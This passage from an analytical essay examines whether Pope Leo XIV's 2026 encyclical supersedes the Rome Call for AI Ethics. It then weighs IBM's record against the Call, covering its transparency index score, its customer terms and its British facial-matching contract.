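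A company can refuse to sign the Call and still talk to the Vatican. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in a public conversation at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical and argued that AI companies could not steer the technology alone.

### Does the encyclical replace the Call?

On 25 May 2026, the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo's demands went well beyond a voluntary pledge. As quoted in The Next Web's *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*, he asked for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that does its job. He also called on states to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from purely military and economic interests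 and place it under rules that protect the common good.

The same article, in The Next Web, states that the encyclical "formally supersedes" the Rome Call, but it cites no decree, announcement or passage of the encyclical to support this. It is also unclear what a formal replacement would involve, because the encyclical is a pope's teaching, while the Call is a pledge among organisations that, in Paglia's words, belongs to those who sign it. Leo could tell the Academy to stop promoting the Call, but he could not withdraw Microsoft's or IBM's signature.

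The substance of the encyclical does not require abandoning the Call either. Leo XIV (2026) cited its paragraphs 97 and 104 in his address of 30 October 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, for the view that people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and, when necessary, refuse some of its applications. That view is compatible with a signatory's pledge under the Call.

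The Academy clearly thought the Call was still in effect. On the day the encyclical came out, Pegoraro opened a conference on AI and human dignity at the Lateran Palace in Rome, where the FAO's director-general, one of the Call's first signatories, also spoke. Pegoraro praised the encyclical and said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026). He has an interest in the Call's survival, but he would also have known if the pope had replaced it.

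The RenAIssance Foundation has been moving towards teaching and dialogue. Its three-year agreement with the UN's University for Peace took effect on 1 February 2026 and covers postgraduate courses, researcher exchanges and joint publications. At the agreement's presentation in March, Ciucci announced a master's programme on peace and AI. The Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) describes the Call as "a concrete method of dialogue between different worlds", which is closer to Benanti's idea of a cultural movement than to a set of obligations.

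The Call's standing within the Vatican has changed. On 16 May 2026, nine days before the encyclical appeared, the Vatican announced an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) lists four departments and three academies as members, including the Academy for Life. The Dicastery, which deals with social questions, coordinates the commission for its first year. The members are to share information, consult experts, help local Churches, and work on policies for the use of AI inside the Holy See. The commission has no stated role in running the Call or checking its signatories. But the Academy, which led the Vatican's dealings with technology companies in 2020, is now one of seven bodies on the Vatican's AI commission.

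Some Church leaders have also begun to openly question ethical codes. Bishop Antonio Staglianò heads a different body, the Pontifical Academy of Theology. In Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026), he predicted that if the Church drew up such a code, profit-driven technology giants would "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". He was speaking of codes in general and did not mention the Call. He proposed a change of heart instead, but that would be no easier to enforce.

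Leo's remedy is more practical. In the October address, at a meeting organised by the Academy for Life, he said that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known and called for institutions, especially international ones, that could put them into practice. He asked for safeguards that the Call does not offer. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear lines of responsibility, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He also insisted on effective human control over decisions that affect life and liberty, citing lists of suspects and border databases as examples.

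Seventeen days later, on 16 November 2026, the Academy signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on the ethical challenges of AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life Sign MoU* reported an earlier partnership between the two, signed in May 2023. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026) describes their talks on AI ethics a week after the encyclical. The new agreement centres on dialogue between religions, and the Foundation's announcement of it does not mention an oversight body.

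## How IBM uses the Call, and how its conduct compares

Nobody outside IBM checks whether the company keeps to the Call. The evidence here comes from IBM's statements about the pledge at the 2020, 2023 and 2024 ceremonies, and from an academic transparency ranking and a British government contract that show some of what the company has done in practice.

### IBM's statements from 2020 to 2024

In his speech at the first signing, Kelly said that IBM put AI ethics before profits and was choosy about its clients, Kahn reported. He also announced that the Bambino Gesù children's hospital would use Watson to collect data and to research brain cancer and rare diseases in children. "We're not going to play games anymore," he said, according to Crux. The hospital project was IBM's most specific offer that day, but the announcement of a plan is not evidence that any patient benefited.

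IBM's next statement, released the day before the interfaith ceremony of January 2023, was more general. IBM (2023) announced that it would reaffirm its commitment. Gil said that all of society's institutions, "including religious ones", should think through the moral implications of scientific advances. He announced no new project and made no claim about IBM's customers. IBM closed the release by describing its approach to AI ethics as "guided by core principles grounded in commitments to Trust and Transparency", which is the language of its own 2018 principles rather than the Call's six.

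In its Hiroshima release of July 2024, IBM mentioned the Call alongside its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency, its AI Ethics Board, its watsonx platform for building and managing AI, and its Granite language models, and described ethics as "infused throughout the company". Six days later the release also appeared in IBM's online community for watsonx.governance, a toolkit for managing and monitoring AI. Customers there would have seen the Call next to a product advertised as providing "responsible, transparent, explainable AI". Companies often use pledges for marketing in this way, but it doesn't show customers whether the product meets the principles.

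In the 2024 release, IBM also made a new argument that open-source AI helps to fulfil the Call. In December 2023 it had co-founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI and soon had more than 100 members, including Meta, NASA and Harvard. IBM wrote that the Alliance wanted to turn AI users into "AI co-creators", in line with the Call's principles of "inclusion, rights and responsibility". None of the six principles mentions open source, but the connection with inclusion is reasonable, because people who could not afford a commercial model can download Granite for free. The connection with responsibility is weaker, since a company that lets anyone download a model gives up most of its control over how people use it. Kelly had said in 2020 that IBM did not hand its technology to just anyone who would pay, but anyone can now download Granite.

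In a 2020 speech, Kelly described AI machines as "simply a reflection of us as humans". Gil made a similar point in Hiroshima, calling AI "just a reflection of its makers", according to IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*. Kelly's wording implies that everyone shares the blame for AI's biases, while Gil's implies that companies like IBM bear more of it. Gil used the idea to argue that many different institutions should develop AI together, and did not discuss the companies' liability.

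### The university network and the Notre Dame lab

IBM's clearest practical work for the Call has been with universities. It co-organised the October 2022 summit with the Pontifical Academy for Life and the University of Notre Dame, and helped set up a network through which universities could build the Call's principles into their courses. The summit programme included talks on who is responsible for responsible AI and on ethics-based auditing. Betsy Greytok, an IBM vice president who worked closely with the company's AI Ethics Board, moderated a panel.

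IBM counted 42 institutions at the summit in its 2023 release and 40 in 2024. According to the programme, eight universities, including Notre Dame, were due to sign the Call at the end, so most of those attending were not expected to sign. In 2023 IBM named itself as one of three organisers, but in 2024 it wrote of "leading" the summit. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, written after the event, supports the 2023 description.

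IBM made a larger commitment to the lab that hosted the summit. In 2020 it promised the lab $20 million over ten years. According to the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report*, a steering committee with equal numbers of members from Notre Dame and IBM governs the lab. Greytok, now co-chair of IBM's AI Ethics Board, is one of IBM's three members.

In 2024 the lab started eleven projects with almost $300,000 in funding, pairing ten Notre Dame academics with fifteen IBM researchers. Several address problems that the Call leaves to developers. One team worked on bias in language models, and another tried to make the models' answers easier to interpret by tying them to structured stores of facts. With a separate grant, researchers built a tool that helps blind people find mistakes in AI-written descriptions of images. Users found five times as many errors when they compared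 several descriptions of the same image as when they had only one.

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab also serves IBM's interests, and is open about it. On its website, the lab says that new technologies risk losing society's trust and that "industry must prove to the world that we can be responsible". Another of the eleven projects developed a way to measure the business value of spending on AI ethics. At the lab's 2025 conference, at IBM's New York offices, participants concluded that ethics "must earn their keep". Paglia had asked for companies willing to bear the costs of ethics. That is a harder test, because the cases that matter most are those where ethical conduct loses money.

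The lab chose the future of work as its 2026 theme and gave initial funding to five projects on workers' dignity and agency as AI systems begin to act on their own. Paul Leonardi of the University of California, Santa Barbara, leads one of the projects, on companies that ask workers to put their own expertise into software that may later change their jobs. The projects fit the hope in the Call's introduction that technology will not gradually replace people. But research on other workplaces does not show how IBM treats its own staff, and that hope does not commit IBM to any limit on job cuts.

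### Granite's transparency score

The strongest outside evidence in IBM's favour concerns transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main AI model. Of its 100 one-point indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards. IBM scored 95 for Granite 3.3. The average was just under 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

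IBM's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was the highest any company had received in the index's three editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that helped to create the index, reports that IBM was one of only two companies whose scores rose significantly between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while the average fell by 17 points.

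IBM's answers in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* are detailed. The company named its main datasets and the firms that license data to it, and estimated that the final training run of one Granite model took 832,102 hours of processor time. Such disclosures also make it possible to check other principles. IBM estimates that about 80 per cent of the documents in Granite's training data, excluding computer code, are in English, and that no other language exceeds 2.3 per cent. Its filters keep twelve languages, but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. In 2020 Kelly insisted on sharing AI with developing nations. Granite is free to download in those countries, but many people there could not expect it to work well in their own language.

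A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that it has behaved well. IBM earned one point for stating that it had no way to detect text written by Granite, and another for confirming that it did not work with governments to test the model after release. Wan and colleagues found that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports and discuss them with the researchers, as IBM did. I don't think that is a serious flaw in IBM's result, because making the effort to publish is a large part of being transparent.

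The index also measures something different from what the Call asks for. In the earlier example of the refused loan, learning what data the bank's model was trained on would help the applicant, but she wants to know why it rated her badly. Newer Granite models can display the reasoning they generate before answering, but only to the user, who in her case is the loan officer.

The results also complicate IBM's argument about open source. Meta (a member of the AI Alliance), DeepSeek and Alibaba all let people download their models, yet they averaged 30 points. Releasing a model openly does not make its developer transparent, and IBM's score is due more to what it published alongside Granite than to the open release itself.

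### What IBM asks of its customers

The Call's principle of responsibility covers both designing and deploying AI. On design, IBM told the index's researchers that its AI Ethics Board reviews Granite models before release and gives feedback to the technical teams. The board is made up of leaders from across the company, including specialists in research, law, policy and privacy. IBM describes the board's role as guiding and supporting decisions, and does not mention a power to stop a release. In 2020 Francis wanted users and educators to have a voice as well as developers, and a board of company leaders is not the kind of body he had in mind.

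IBM's terms for watsonx are more specific than the Call about deployment. Customers agree not to use the models for mass surveillance or racial profiling. They also agree not to hide from people that they are interacting with AI, so the Call's demand that people know when they are dealing with a machine is a contract term. Customers may not let the models make fully automated decisions in critical processes or where someone's legal rights are at stake. This rule might not help the loan applicant, because a bank could keep a loan officer in the process who simply follows the rating.

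IBM's conduct is weakest on enforcement. It does not monitor or log what customers enter into the models or what comes out, although customers can set up monitoring themselves. It relies on methods such as customers reporting their own high-risk activity, and suspends those who break the rules. It lost a point in the index because it publishes no figures on how often this happens. The Call's principles also include privacy, which is a good reason not to read customers' data. But the lack of monitoring is hard to reconcile with Kelly's statement in 2020 that IBM made sure its clients used the technology well.

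These terms do not apply to people who download Granite from open-source sites. IBM publishes a guide to recommended and discouraged uses, but the licence does not restrict how those people use the model.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is the Call's only example of a technology that especially needs regulation. On 8 June 2020, just over three months after the signing, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest step yet by a large technology company against discriminatory uses of facial recognition.

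IBM continued to work on police databases. In August 2020, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM had signed a contract with Britain's interior ministry to build a platform for police to search several databases, including for biometric matches.

A larger contract followed on 28 June 2023. According to the award notice from the Home Office (2023), IBM's British subsidiary was to provide a platform for matching fingerprints and faces over five years, with an option to extend by three. The third of the five stages would put face-matching software on the platform for immigration, and the last was "facial matching for law enforcement". The value in the notice was £65.7 million, but Biometric Update reported that officials later corrected it to £54.7 million.

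In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding compared the contract with IBM's earlier statements. The platform uses one-to-many matching, which compares one person's photo with a whole database. In September 2020, IBM had described this as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling and other human rights abuses. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no use of one-to-many matching was compatible with human rights law.

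IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition or support its use for mass surveillance. He said the platform helped police and immigration services identify suspects from fingerprints and photos, and could not take in video, which is normally needed to scan faces in a crowd.

IBM can fairly argue that it kept to the wording of its promise. A system built for one government is arguably not a general-purpose product, and searching for a suspect's photo is different from scanning a crowd. IBM may not supply the face-matching software either. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests identifies an algorithm from another company, Idemia, as the one intended for a new national facial matching service. If that service runs on IBM's platform, IBM will be hosting another firm's software. But IBM had singled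 out one-to-many matching as the most dangerous kind, and then agreed to build a platform for it. Anyone who took the 2020 letter to mean that IBM was leaving this business had reason to feel misled.

TechSpot found that Krishna's post containing the letter had disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022. The removal is poor evidence that IBM had abandoned the promise, because it happened more than a year before the contract and Mufti reaffirmed the promise in 2023.

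The contract breaks no rule in the Call, because the Call does not ban any use of facial recognition. However, the Call's ban on discrimination would apply if the system made more mistakes with some groups than with others. IBM has supported regulation, as the Call asks. In 2020, Axios noted IBM's support for "targeted regulation" of AI, and later that year IBM called for US export controls on facial recognition.

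### Did the Call change what IBM does?

Some of IBM's conduct fits the Call well but could have happened without it. IBM published its principles two years before it signed the Call, and their title already included transparency. By 2025 it had made seven other voluntary commitments on AI and disinformation, including the White House commitments and the EU's AI Pact. Conduct that fits the Call may also fit several of those.

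The protests over the murder of George Floyd explain IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition better than the Call does, even though the withdrawal came so soon after the signing that it looks like the strongest case for the Call's influence. Krishna gave a reason other than the Call. In the sentence that the press quoted most, he objected to uses inconsistent with IBM's "values and Principles of Trust and Transparency". He wrote the letter during the protests, and its title, reproduced in the commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, refers to racial justice reform. Within days, Amazon and Microsoft both stopped selling facial recognition to US police departments. Only Microsoft had signed the Call, and the protests better explain both companies' decisions too.

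The transparency index supports the same conclusion. Microsoft signed the Call on the same day as IBM but declined to take part in the 2025 index. Writer and AI21 Labs, which the Academy has not named among its technology signatories, had the highest scores after IBM. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such companies to be considerably more transparent than those focused on consumers.

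In its 2023 and 2024 releases, IBM does not attribute any decision about a product, customer or sale to the Call. The closest it comes is saying that the AI Alliance is "in line with" the Call's principles, which describes only a resemblance. The university network does exist to teach those principles, but it affects university courses rather than IBM's products.

Even that connection has become harder to see. The lab's annual report for 2025–26 does not mention the Call, although it describes two Notre Dame professors' work with the Vatican on AI, including meetings that informed Leo's encyclical. The Call is also missing from the list of commitments that IBM gave to the transparency index, but that question covered only promises to governments.

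The Call could still have influenced IBM in ways that leave little trace in company documents. Greytok took part in the 2022 summit and now helps to run both the AI Ethics Board and the lab, so ideas could easily have passed between the summit and those two bodies. A public pledge may also help employees who want to argue against a sale. Benanti's hope for a cultural movement depends on this kind of influence. To show that it occurred, IBM would need to describe a decision it would have made differently if Kelly had not signed.
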